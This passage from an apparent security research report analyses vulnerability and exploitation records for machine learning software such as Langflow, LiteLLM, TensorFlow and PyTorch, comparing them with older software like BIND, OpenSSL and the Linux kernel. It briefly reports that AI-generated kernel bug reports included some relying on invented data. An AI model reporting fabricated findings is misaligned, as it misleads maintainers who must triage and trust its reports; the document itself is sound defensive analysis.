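Broader data also point to orchestration software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, of which 28 (5.7%) were in AI products. Those products include Langflow, LiteLLM, Ray, MLflow, Ollama and n8n, a program for automating workflows, but not TensorFlow, PyTorch or Nvidia's software. In all of 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, of which 14 were in AI products, according to its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026).

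AI products are still a small target compared with older software. Systems for managing websites, such as WordPress and its plugins, accounted for a third of the 495.

A flaw can appear on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities without proof that an attack on it worked. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* compares several of these lists and grades the evidence for 3,136 listed flaws. The best evidence is of successful exploitation for 79% of them, a confirmed compromise for 11%, and only attempts for 10%.

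### Exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones

Attackers have exploited a much larger share of the recorded flaws in some components than in others. The Langflow and LiteLLM totals are from Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, and the PyTorch total is from Corgea's list, with duplicates removed. For all software, Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* gives the number of flaws CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and the number of CVE records published that year.

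| Software | CVE records | In CISA's catalogue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 432 | 0 | 0% |
| PyTorch | 32 | None known | 0% |
| Ray | No comparable total | 1 | Unknown |
| Langflow | 121 | 6 | 5.0% |
| LiteLLM | 35 | 3 | 8.6% |
| All software, 2025 | 48,196 | 241 | 0.5% |

Langflow's share is about ten times the figure for all software. LiteLLM's share is higher but less certain, because Expel also gives a total of 40 records, which would make the share 7.5%. If Ray had about 70 records, a single listed flaw would give it a share equal to VulnCheck's 1.4%.

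VulnCheck's 1.4% for all software is based on a longer list of exploited flaws than this table uses, so it is a poor comparison for the table's figures. VulnCheck's list includes 12 of Langflow's 121 flaws, or 9.9%, which is seven times the figure for all software. The 1.4% divides the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, many of them years old, by the CVE records published in those six months, so it isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. A closer estimate of that chance, also from VulnCheck, is that attackers had exploited about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year.

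The 1.4% partly reflects how hard people are searching for flaws. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, but new CVE records rose by 45%, so the ratio fell even though attackers were exploiting more flaws.

None of TensorFlow's 432 flaws are in CISA's catalogue, but this is only weak evidence that its rate of listed flaws is below average. At the 0.5% rate for all software, about two would be listed. If each flaw independently had that chance, the probability that none would be listed is 0.995^432, or about 11%. TensorFlow's record is therefore consistent with an average rate, though not with Langflow's. PyTorch also has no listed flaws, but this is almost no evidence about its rate, because the average rate would predict only 0.16 among its 32 flaws.

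Expel gives a much higher figure for AI software in general, 4.2% of more than 1,250 CVE records, but it counts published demonstrations and high EPSS forecasts as evidence of exploitation, as well as attacks. Nine of the ten products in its table have exactly three exploited flaws, probably because Expel profiles only the top three for each. One of the three listed for LiteLLM is the record for the malicious code in Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

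### Three-day deadlines

An entry in the catalogue also sets a deadline for federal agencies. In May 2025 they had 21 days to fix the first Langflow flaw, as thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability* shows, but they had only three to fix the LiteLLM flaw that CISA added on 8 May 2026. CISA's directive of June 2026 made such short deadlines general policy. Agencies may now have to patch the most urgent flaws within three days, according to Garrity.

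CISA gave agencies three days to fix the flaws in Ray in August and Kestra in September, but 14 days for LiteLLM's June and September entries, so AI software does not automatically count as urgent. Other kinds of software get short deadlines too. On 2 September, CISA also gave agencies three days to fix flaws in SonicWall's remote-access appliances and Sangoma's telephone software, according to eSecurity Planet.

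Even three days may be too long, since attackers exploited the Marimo flaw within 10 hours of its advisory, according to Security Unlocked. An owner who cannot patch that fast needs to put the program behind a firewall or a login before anyone announces a flaw.

### Scans of exposed servers

Internet scans add to the record of past attacks by showing which systems attackers could try to reach. The largest recent scan of AI software in general is from Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September that the company's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which means the web server required credentials before responding.

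The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone. Many programs send an ordinary web page that asks for a password, and others let anyone see a status message but require a key to use the model. A scan that checks only for HTTP-level access control would count both as unprotected.

Intruder, a security company, tested servers more directly. It searched certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption, and found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services, according to Foxxe Labs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. It then sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. About 31% answered without requiring credentials. An answer proves that a stranger can use the model, but not that the stranger can run code or read private data. Intruder's method also misses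 many home and test machines, because servers without a certificate would not be in the logs.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, which scans the whole internet, reports 12,520 MCP servers that accepted connections without credentials, on 8,758 internet addresses. Censys found them with a probe that requests a list of each server's tools and data but never uses them. One address can host several servers, so the server count is about two fifths higher than the address count, and a report could give either as the number of "exposed servers". The danger also varies a lot with the tools, since leaving a server open is harmless if it looks up the weather but not if it edits a company's files.

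A count over a long period can be much larger than the number of servers online on any one day, because it includes cloud machines rented for only an afternoon and counts a home connection again each time the provider changes its address. If 10,000 machines were always online and each got a new address every week, a scanner that counted addresses would report 130,000 after 13 weeks.

Decoys inflate the totals too. VulnCheck's copies of Langflow are meant to look like carelessly configured installations, and one ran an old version with automatic login. Any scanner would correctly report it as exposed and vulnerable, although no company's data was at risk. Security companies rarely publish the addresses of their decoys, so other researchers can't subtract them from the totals.

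Scans also miss servers on internal networks and copies of Ray on developers' own computers. The most useful scans test for one specific weakness, as Shriki's did on public LiteLLM servers. VulnCheck likewise found hundreds of Langflow servers that were online and still vulnerable. That is far fewer than 36,769, but it is closer to the number of machines an attacker could take over.

### Ranking the layers

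The table ranks the layers by the danger they pose to a typical company that runs models on its own or rented machines. The figures for recorded flaws and severity shares come from Girnus and colleagues, whose categories only roughly match the layers. For example, their category for language model tools includes both Langflow and vLLM, although vLLM is serving software.

| Rank and layer | Recorded flaws, 2018–2025 | High or critical | Who can reach it | What an attacker gains | Known exploitation |
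|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestration software | 1,243 | 45% | Anyone online, if it is exposed | Code execution, keys, connected tools | At least 11 of the 13 entries in CISA's catalogue |
| 2. Installed packages | 114 | 47% | Anyone who steals a publishing token | Everything the installing account can reach | Several campaigns, some without CVE numbers |
| 3. Serving software | 876 | 40% | Usually the internal network, sometimes anyone online | GPU time, models, often code execution | Some, including Ollama |
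| 4. GPU drivers and container tools | 3,127 | 18% | Someone who can already run code or supply a container image | Control of the whole machine | None known for Nvidia's |
| 5. Model file loaders | 1,624, including operators | 33%, including operators | Anyone whose file a user loads | The user's own permissions | Many suspicious files, few known victims |
| 6. Framework operators | Included in row 5 | Included in row 5 | Mostly the model's author | Usually a crash | None known |

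The severity column is the least reliable. Girnus and colleagues rate 48.9% of all scored flaws as high or critical, yet the share in every category is lower. This is probably because the category shares include records without a score, which make up nearly half the total. The 18% for GPUs may therefore be low because many GPU records lack scores, not because the flaws are mild.

Orchestration software ranks first because it is often online, holds keys to other systems, and runs code as part of its job. This is also the best-supported judgement in the table, since several organisations independently recorded attacks. Some of the lead may come from where they looked, though. Wiz and VulnCheck set up decoys for Langflow and similar programs, and those decoys could not record attacks on other kinds of software.

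Packages rank second in risk despite having the fewest records. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 required neither an exposed server nor a mistake by the people who installed the package. How often such attacks happen is very uncertain because the evidence comes from a handful of campaigns, but each attack can reach thousands of companies within hours.

Serving software has many of the same weaknesses as orchestration software, such as requiring no login and loading pickle data from the network. It ranks lower because companies more often keep it behind another program and fewer attacks on it are known. A company that puts an inference server directly online should rank it first.

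The risk from drivers and container tools is the hardest to judge. Researchers can clearly break them. Nvidia accounts for 15 of the 35 AI flaws that Girnus and colleagues report from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from the people who find them. Yet VulnCheck's data for early 2026 includes no known attack on Nvidia's software. Attackers may not need such flaws, since a hijacked Langflow server already gives them keys and computing power. They may also be exploiting the flaws unnoticed, because an intruder with full control of a machine can delete the evidence. A cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers should secure this layer first, because every customer can already run code on its machines.

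Model file loaders are a danger to people who download models from strangers. Protect AI has flagged thousands of models on Hugging Face, so risky files are common, but the flags don't show that anyone was attacked, and few victims have come forward. Safer defaults in PyTorch and Keras have reduced the risk for people who keep those libraries up to date.

Framework operators rank last in risk, although most of TensorFlow's CVE records concern flaws in them. An attacker usually has to supply the model to reach these flaws, and could do more harm with a model that writes files than with one that causes a crash. The evidence that operators are safe is also weak, because a crash caused by malicious input looks much like one caused by an ordinary bug, and engineers may just restart the server.

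## How does the record compare with that of earlier internet software?

Other software went through waves of recorded vulnerabilities long before TensorFlow existed. Six older programs are useful for comparison, because a large part of the internet came to depend on each of them:

- Sendmail carried much of the internet's email in the 1980s and 1990s.
- BIND looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com.
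- Apache HTTP Server sends web pages to browsers.
- PHP is a programming language for building those pages.
- OpenSSL encrypts connections between computers.
- The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers, including most of those that train and run models.

### CVE totals

Sendmail's total is a poor guide, because many of its worst flaws became known before the CVE list began in 1999. PHP's total is hard to isolate, because a search for "PHP" also finds flaws in thousands of websites and plugins that use it. For OpenSSL, the yearly figures are more useful than the total, because a single flaw in 2014 changed them.

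The other three are easier to compare with TensorFlow and PyTorch. The kernel figures below come from Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026), the Apache figures from CVEfeed, and the BIND figures from Radical Notion's *ISC bind Vulnerabilities* and stack.watch.

| Software | CVE records | Yearly figures |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Over 20,000 by 30 November 2026 | 2,667 for 2025, 9,787 for 2026 |
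| Apache HTTP Server | 323 by July 2025 | About 11 a year on average since 1996 |
| BIND | 212 | 6 in 2025, at least 38 in 2026 |
| TensorFlow | 432 | Peak of 200 in 2021 |
| PyTorch | 32 | 24 with numbers from 2025 |

TensorFlow collected more vulnerability records in five years than Apache did in 29. The Linux kernel has about 46 times as many as TensorFlow, but few people would say the danger differs by that much.

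BIND is the best match for TensorFlow in one respect, because many of its recorded flaws also only stop the program. In the list of advisories from ISC, the organisation that maintains BIND, many titles include the phrase "may terminate unexpectedly". In CVE-2015-5477, a typical case, a malformed query makes an internal check fail and BIND shuts itself down, much as TensorFlow does when an operator receives an array of the wrong shape. But someone who crashes a TensorFlow operator usually had to supply the model first, while anyone on the internet can send a query to a public name server. When a company's name servers stop, its website and email soon become unreachable.

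CVE-2015-5477 is also the only BIND flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added it on 8 October 2026, eleven years after its disclosure. Until then the catalogue had no BIND entry, although the Lion worm had spread through a BIND flaw in 2001. The catalogue began in 2021 and is a weak record of earlier attacks. TensorFlow's advisories are recent, so its absence from the catalogue is stronger evidence against exploitation than BIND's was, but CISA can still add a flaw years after its disclosure.

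### Vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code

Large programs have more places for mistakes, so engineers often divide the number of flaws by the amount of code. In January 2023 TensorFlow had 2,263,966 lines of C and C++ and 687,408 lines of Python, according to Lai and colleagues, or about 2.95 million lines in total. Its 432 recorded vulnerabilities therefore come to about 0.15 per thousand lines.

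The table repeats the calculation for other software. The Linux kernel's line count, 40 million, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*. The figure for OpenBSD, whose developers prioritized security, comes from *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006).

| Software | Records | Thousands of lines | Records per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
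| Linux kernel, November 2026 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.50 |
| Linux kernel, end of 2025 | 9,746 | 40,000 | 0.24 |
| TensorFlow | 432 | 2,951 | 0.15 |
| OpenCV, January 2023 | 35 | 1,408 | 0.025 |
| PyTorch | 32 | 1,988 | 0.016 |
| OpenBSD, 1998–2005 | 140 | 21,300 | 0.007 |

TensorFlow's density is about 22 times OpenBSD's and less than a third of the kernel's. Neither ratio measures quality well. The kernel's density doubled in eleven months while the amount of code hardly changed, so its developers cannot have written twice as many mistakes per line. PyTorch had one record in January 2023, which gave it a density of 0.0005, and its density is now about 32 times as high.

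The densities also rely on different ways of counting vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one, whereas TensorFlow's developers often published a separate advisory for each operator with the same mistake. Leaving out the 184 TensorFlow advisories for failed checks, divisions by zero and null pointers would cut its density to 0.08.

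The line counts have problems too. OpenBSD's 21.3 million lines include every line that developers added or changed during the study, even if they later replaced it, while the other figures are snapshots. Most of the kernel is drivers and other code that a given machine never uses. Vulnerability records also accumulate, so a program's density rises with age even if its size stays the same.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

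OpenSSL's counts show how much one famous flaw can change a project's record. Heartbleed, or CVE-2014-0160, became public on 7 April 2014. It was in the heartbeat feature, with which one computer checks that another is still connected:

1. A computer sends a short message, states the message's length and asks for a copy back.
2. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking how many had really arrived.
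3. An attacker could therefore send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory. This could include passwords or the private key that protects the server's connections.

Heartbleed is an ordinary out-of-bounds read, like dozens in TensorFlow's list. It was serious because hundreds of thousands of public web servers ran the code and an attack left no trace in their usual logs. The severity score barely reflects this. Heartbleed gets 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 because it directly harms only confidentiality, while NIST gave 7.8 to the TensorFlow Lite flaw involving a looping graph.

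Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers received about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterwards, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to a fund for neglected open-source projects. The fund paid for full-time work on OpenSSL, and researchers began to read the code closely. The developers disclosed about five flaws in 2013, about 20 in 2014, and more than 30 in each of 2015 and 2016.

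Many of the flaws people found were old. CVE-2014-0224, disclosed two months after Heartbleed, had been in OpenSSL since its first release in 1998. OpenSSL was probably becoming safer in the years when its record looked worst. Attention had a similar effect on PHP in March 2007, when the researcher Stefan Esser ran a "Month of PHP Bugs" and published more than 40 flaws.

The 2021 rise in reported TensorFlow flaws resembles these cases, because a few teams found most of the flaws and many of them were old. But Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL by putting real servers at risk, while researchers turned to TensorFlow although no attack on it was known.

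### The kernel's change of rules

A change in rules raised the Linux kernel's count of CVE records. Before 2024, organisations such as Red Hat assigned CVE numbers to kernel flaws, at most a few hundred a year. On 13 February 2024 the kernel's developers announced that they had become a numbering authority. They published their thousandth CVE record 78 days later, according to kernellogger (2024). LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* reports that by 2025 the kernel was the largest single source of CVE records.

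Lee Jones, one of the three people who assigned the numbers, describes the procedure in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024). Each of the three read every change to the stable versions of the kernel and voted on whether it fixed a possible security problem. A change with three votes got a number, and one with two got a second review. The team assigned 863 numbers from 16,514 changes, or about 5%. It withdrew numbers when others showed they were mistaken.

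The team counts crashes, lock-ups and data leaks without judging how severe each one is. Jones argues that such judgements are impossible, because the kernel runs on everything from phones to supercomputers and a flaw that no attacker can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another. TensorFlow's developers are also uncertain about how people use their code, but in about 2023 they narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. Differences between the two totals after that date mostly reflect these policies.

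The new rules also raised the counts for earlier years. When the team reached 10,000 numbers, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) posted a table that sorts the records by the year in which developers fixed each flaw. Of the 9,746 records still valid, 4,256 were for fixes from 2023 or earlier, before the team existed. The total for 2022 rose from 1,098 in April 2025 to 2,041 by the end of 2025, so 2022 would have looked much safer to a researcher who downloaded the figures in April.

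The projects also differ in who controls their CVE numbers. The Linux kernel documentation says that a CVE number for a supported kernel version should not be treated as valid if an organisation other than the kernel project assigned it. PyTorch's developers have no such control in practice, and outsiders created many of the project's 2025 records.

The rules do not explain the kernel's second jump. According to TechSpot (2026), each release from 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 CVEs, but the number then rose to nearly 2,000, mostly because AI tools were searching the code. In July 2026 members of a security mailing list discussed a batch of 432 kernel CVEs, which happens to equal the number of TensorFlow's numbered advisories from six years. Kroah-Hartman replied in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Greg KH, 2026) that the kernel "isn't 'special' here".

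Greg Kroah-Hartman also sees the Linux kernel's first place in CVE counts as a sign of responsible reporting, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). The kernel had 2,308 records in the first half of 2026, against 843 for all of Microsoft's products. He has a stake in this interpretation, but it fits the evidence. Microsoft can fix a flaw that its own staff find without publishing a record, while every fix to the kernel is public.

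### Do programs run out of flaws?

If developers fix flaws faster than they add new ones, the number left to find should fall, and a long list of old advisories might be reassuring. Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched old versions of the code to find when each first appeared.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study period began. Lines unchanged since the first version made up a similar share (61%) of the last version, so the old code was about as vulnerable as the rest.

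Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period (95% confidence interval 43 to 73) to 28 in the second (18 to 38), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the gaps between reports. Under this model, the rate slowed from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By then, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

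The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported were still undiscovered after two and a half years, even though the developers had already searched the software thoroughly.

Ozment and Schechter's study was partly a reply to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which had found that the rate at which flaws are discovered in a program might well stay constant for years. If it does, finding and fixing flaws makes little difference to how many remain. They had more accurate dates than Rescorla, but they studied one unusually careful project. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although new code was not necessarily safer than old code.

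None of this proves that the flaws are running out, because the rate of reports also depends on how hard people search. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure search effort, but they noticed its likely effect in OpenBSD 2.4, which introduced OpenSSL and other security software. The new code in that version had 33 reported flaws per million lines, five times the average, perhaps because security code attracts people who look for flaws.

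BIND's recent figures show that a better search can reverse a decline in recorded flaws. After decades of inspection, BIND had six recorded flaws in 2025, then at least 38 in 2026. A model based on BIND's reports up to 2025 would have forecast the 2026 count very poorly.

TensorFlow's sudden fall in advisories after 2022, which coincided with a new definition, is not the kind of decline that Ozment and Schechter found.

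### The quiet period after release

New software often has a clean record because nobody has studied it yet. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including BIND, Apache and PHP. They counted only flaws with a demonstrated practical attack, and compared the time from a release to its first such flaw with the time from the first to the second.

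In 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%, the wait from release to the first exploitable flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. The researchers call this early quiet period a honeymoon. Ordinary bugs follow the opposite pattern, appearing fastest just after a release, when the obvious ones are still there.

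They think the honeymoon lasts until attackers become familiar with the program, and two other findings support this. In 77% of cases the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so it was not an obvious new mistake. The honeymoon was also relatively shorter when the flaw was in old code, which attackers had already had time to learn.

Part of the effect may arise because developers often disclose several flaws on the same day, which makes the interval between the first and second very short whether or not attackers have learned anything. The comparison is also between releases of popular products, and a program that nobody uses might have a far longer honeymoon.

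TensorFlow fits the pattern. Google released it in November 2015, but its first numbered advisories date from 2018, and large numbers followed only in 2020 and 2021, after Qihoo 360 and Baidu had built up tools and experience. PyTorch went even longer with few advisories. So a short list of advisories for a new agent framework or MCP server is very weak evidence that it is safe.

The honeymoon period between a program's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability will probably get shorter. An AI model can read a whole program in hours. Much machine learning software also contains copied code, so someone who understands a flaw in one program that serves models can immediately look for it in others.

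### Does machine learning software have more vulnerabilities than web servers?

JFrog, the security company that examined MLflow and similar platforms, concluded in 2024 that machine learning software has more vulnerabilities than mature categories such as web servers and DevOps tools, which automate building and releasing software. TechRadar's *Open source machine learning systems are highly vulnerable to security threats* reports that JFrog found 22 flaws in 15 machine learning projects within a few months.

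Those 22 flaws are not enough on their own to compare machine learning software with earlier internet software. They average about 1.5 per project, but there is no figure for how many the same researchers would have found in 15 web servers. JFrog also chose which projects to examine, and a company that searches one kind of software will find flaws in that kind.

CVE totals give the claim some support, but it depends on the project:

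| Software | Records | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, critical and high severity only | 38 | 2 years | 19 |
| Apache HTTP Server, all severities | 323 | 29 years | 11 |
| PyTorch, all severities | 1 | Up to January 2023 | Less than 1 |

MLflow's vulnerability count is clearly higher than Apache's, even though it leaves out less severe flaws. But huntr's rewards probably raised MLflow's count. PyTorch's count was far lower than Apache's for most of PyTorch's history, but few people would conclude that PyTorch was safer.

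Attackers' behaviour might be a better test. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws lists five for Apache, or 1.5% of Apache's records, and one for BIND, or 0.5%. The share is 5.0% for Langflow and 8.6% for LiteLLM. But the catalogue mostly covers recent attacks, so all five Apache flaws have CVE numbers from 2019 or later. Counting only records from 2019 onward would make Apache's share several times higher, and it might be close to Langflow's.

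The basic mistakes in programs such as LiteLLM support JFrog's claim better than the numbers do. A fair comparison of the numbers would require the same team to spend equal time searching a web server, a build tool and a machine learning platform of similar size, using one definition of a vulnerability for all three.

### The Morris worm and Code Red

The first internet programs came from a small community of universities and laboratories, and many of them trusted any machine that could connect. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one Unix computer to another. It had four ways in, and each has a counterpart in machine learning software:

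| The worm's route | A similar weakness |
|---|---|
| Sendmail's debugging mode, which many suppliers had left on, ran commands from a remote sender | Langflow's code checker ran code without a login |
| A program that gave out information about users did not check the length of a request | Operators and model readers do not check the sizes they receive |
| Remote login features trusted other machines on the network | Ray and TensorFlow's built-in server accepted work from anyone who could connect |
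| People had chosen passwords that were easy to guess | Some LiteLLM servers accepted a default master key |

The Morris worm checked whether each machine was already running a copy, but one time in seven it stayed regardless of the result. Copies piled up until the machines became too slow to use. A similar accident exposed the malware in the poisoned LiteLLM packages of 2026. By a common estimate, the Morris worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The US government responded by funding the first national team for handling computer security emergencies.

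In 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a single flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server. The server's indexing feature copied part of a web address into memory without properly checking its length. The feature was on by default, and many people did not know that their machines were running a web server. Microsoft had published a patch on 18 June, but so few owners had installed it that on 19 July Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

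No known attack on machine learning software comes close to this. One reason is that there are fewer targets. CVE Details' *Apache » Http Server* counts 20.3 million internet addresses that run Apache, about 550 times the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints that Mysterium VPN found. A worm that infected every one of those endpoints would reach a tenth as many machines as Code Red did.

But machine counts understate what an attacker could gain. A worm that infected a typical computer in 1988 or 2001 gained little besides that computer's files and a place to spread from. A LiteLLM gateway holds keys to other companies' services, and a hijacked Langflow server may be able to send email or change a database. Attackers can also get past firewalls by putting malicious code in the package repository, a route Code Red could not use. Three hours of malicious LiteLLM downloads may have reached more organisations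 than a scan for open LiteLLM servers would find.

### How the older software became safer

Some of the most effective repairs limited the damage a flaw could do, rather than fixing flaws one by one. Sendmail long ran as one large program with full control of the machine, so almost any serious mistake in it gave an attacker the same control. Postfix, a rival that came out in 1998, divided the work among small programs, most of which had few rights. A flaw in the program that reads incoming mail therefore gives an attacker much less control. Engineers call this privilege separation. The developers of OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins, adopted it in 2002, and administrators began to run BIND from accounts with limited rights.

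Safer defaults helped people who didn't read the manual. PHP once let visitors set variables in a website's programs through the web address, which allowed them to skip some login checks. PHP's developers turned this feature off by default in 2002 but didn't remove it until 2012 because many old websites needed it. After the Code Red worm, Microsoft stopped installing its web server, IIS, by default in Windows Server 2003.

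These improvements may leave the number of CVE records unchanged. Ozment and Schechter point out that OpenBSD's developers made memory errors harder to exploit by placing data at random addresses. Each error still counted as a vulnerability, although it did less harm.

Machine learning developers have most readily copied the safer defaults of earlier internet software. PyTorch and Keras now restrict what a model file can do when it is loaded, and vLLM's and LMCache's developers have closed services that used to listen on every network interface. Ray offers access tokens but still leaves them off by default, as PHP did with a safer setting before 2002.

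Privilege separation is less common. KServe isolates models from one another, and LMCache's containers now run with fewer privileges. TensorFlow's developers tell users to run unfamiliar models in a sandbox but leave users to build the sandbox themselves. In LiteLLM and Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the programs that handle outsiders' input also have far-reaching access. A more cautious design would keep input handling separate from that access.

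Funding is uneven, as it was before Heartbleed. Google pays people to work on TensorFlow, and PyTorch has had a foundation with large corporate members since 2022. But many programs depend on llama.cpp, and five of the ten flaws that Cyera reported in it were still there almost a year after the first report. No comparable incident to Heartbleed has yet forced companies to ask who maintains such projects.

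### Faster releases and automated searches

The slow improvement in OpenBSD depended on code that stayed the same for years. Machine learning software changes faster. By January 2023 TensorFlow's developers had made 149,895 changes in a little over seven years, or about 57 a day. The kernel's developers merge about 250 a day, according to Rupture Brief Tech, but into nearly 14 times as much code, so TensorFlow had about three times as many changes per line. This ratio is rough because changes vary in size. A project that keeps replacing its code also keeps adding flaws that nobody has had time to find.

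The search for vulnerabilities has also become much faster. Willy Tarreau, a kernel security developer, said in April 2026 that in about two years bug reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. He said that most of the recent reports were correct and that different people now often reported the same bug (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Researchers could use duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws are left, which Ozment and Schechter had no way to do. Suppose one tool finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 on both lists. The second tool has found a fifth of the first tool's flaws. If it finds a fifth of all flaws, the total is about 80 × 5, or 400. Similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which would make this estimate too low. Even so, a rising share of duplicates would be a better sign of progress than a falling number of advisories.

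Automated reports also create a lot of work. Kroah-Hartman examined a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 vulnerabilities in the kernel. Rupture Brief Tech gives his breakdown:

- 24 reports described a crash without any further detail.
- 15 were real bugs that developers had already fixed.
- 14 were not bugs, and three more relied on invented data.
- 26 were real and needed attention, including six duplicates.

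The categories add up to 82, an error that Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' arithmetic. Of the 20 distinct bugs that needed attention, seven required someone to open a malicious disk image, which the kernel's developers do not regard as a security problem. Other exclusions left ten. The kernel's developers define vulnerabilities very broadly, but they still exclude some attacks that begin with a stranger's file, as TensorFlow's developers do with models.

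Only ten real repairs came from the 79 reports, but Tarreau's experience suggests that this yield is not typical of the reports now reaching the kernel. Developers also use AI to catch mistakes before release. Sashiko, an open-source program that usually runs on a Google model, reviews proposed kernel changes. It made more than 170,000 reviews in its first six months. In a test on 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed, it caught just over half. It has also found about 5,000 bugs in surrounding code. These are listed in a separate database that nobody has time to maintain.

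Attackers benefit from the same speed. According to Kroah-Hartman, the average time from discovering a flaw to a working attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2026. Owners of IIS servers had a month to install Microsoft's patch before Code Red's largest outbreak, while owners of public Langflow servers had about 20 hours in March 2026. Kroah-Hartman still considers people who don't update their systems a bigger problem than the faster attacks.

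## Do essential services depend on this software enough to call it critical infrastructure?

People who call machine learning software critical infrastructure may mean any of three things: that a government has designated it as such, that essential services such as electricity and hospitals would fail without it, or that one flaw could disable many services at once. Each claim can be true without the others. A government can designate a data centre without considering the software inside, and a hospital may depend on software that no government has designated. A flaw can also affect thousands of companies without interrupting essential services.

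### American definitions

US law defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, which Congress passed in October 2001, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress mentioned telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport as sectors on which the country depends, but listed no products.

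Software can qualify as a virtual asset, but a framework fits the definition of critical infrastructure badly. TensorFlow exists as a huge number of separate copies, so it can't fail as a single unit the way a power station can. The installed copies would keep running even if Google deleted the public source code. A widespread failure would require something that disabled many copies at once, such as a faulty update or a flaw that attackers exploited everywhere, and the harm would depend on what those copies were doing.

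The same is true of serving software. Suppose an electricity company uses vLLM to answer customers' questions. If vLLM stopped, customers would wait longer for an answer but would still have power. The failure would be much more serious if the company used vLLM to decide which power lines to disconnect. The legal definition therefore suits a particular installation better than vLLM as a product.

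Officials have trouble applying the definition to physical assets too. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure as one of four lasting concerns.

In Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, President Biden told NIST to write a separate definition for critical software so that federal agencies would buy and run such software more carefully. Under NIST's definition, software is critical if it has at least one of five attributes or directly depends on a component that has one.

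| Attribute | TensorFlow | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges | No, an ordinary account is enough | No, an ordinary account is enough |
| Has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources | Arguably, through its GPU code and built-in server | Arguably, because it accepts network requests and uses GPUs |
| Controls access to data or operational technology | No | Barely, although it can require a key |
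| Performs a function critical to trust, such as network protection | No | No |
| Operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access | No | No |

The answers in the second row depend on how broadly one reads "direct access". Almost every program uses a processor or a network, so a literal reading would include nearly all software. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, raised this objection in a blog post soon after NIST published the definition, asking "is any software not critical?" The rule about dependencies makes the definition even broader, because vLLM is built on PyTorch and would therefore be critical if PyTorch is.

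NIST narrowed the definition in practice with a preliminary list of 11 product categories, such as web browsers and network monitoring tools. None is specifically for machine learning. Nvidia's Container Toolkit fits the category for operating systems, virtual machine software and container environments much better than TensorFlow does. LiteLLM could qualify under the category for managing identities and credentials, because it stores companies' keys and controls who can use them.

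NIST defines critical software by what a program can do to a computer system, not by what the public would lose if the program stopped working. A password manager at a small accountancy firm can therefore be critical software even though the firm is not critical infrastructure. Staff at the National Vulnerability Database use this definition to help decide which records to analyse first, so the priority given to a program's records doesn't show that essential services depend on the program.

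### European and British rules

European and British rules mostly apply to the organisations that provide a service or to finished products.

| Measure | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in 18 sectors | Software as such |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Digital products supplied commercially in the EU | Most duties for open-source software that its makers do not monetise |
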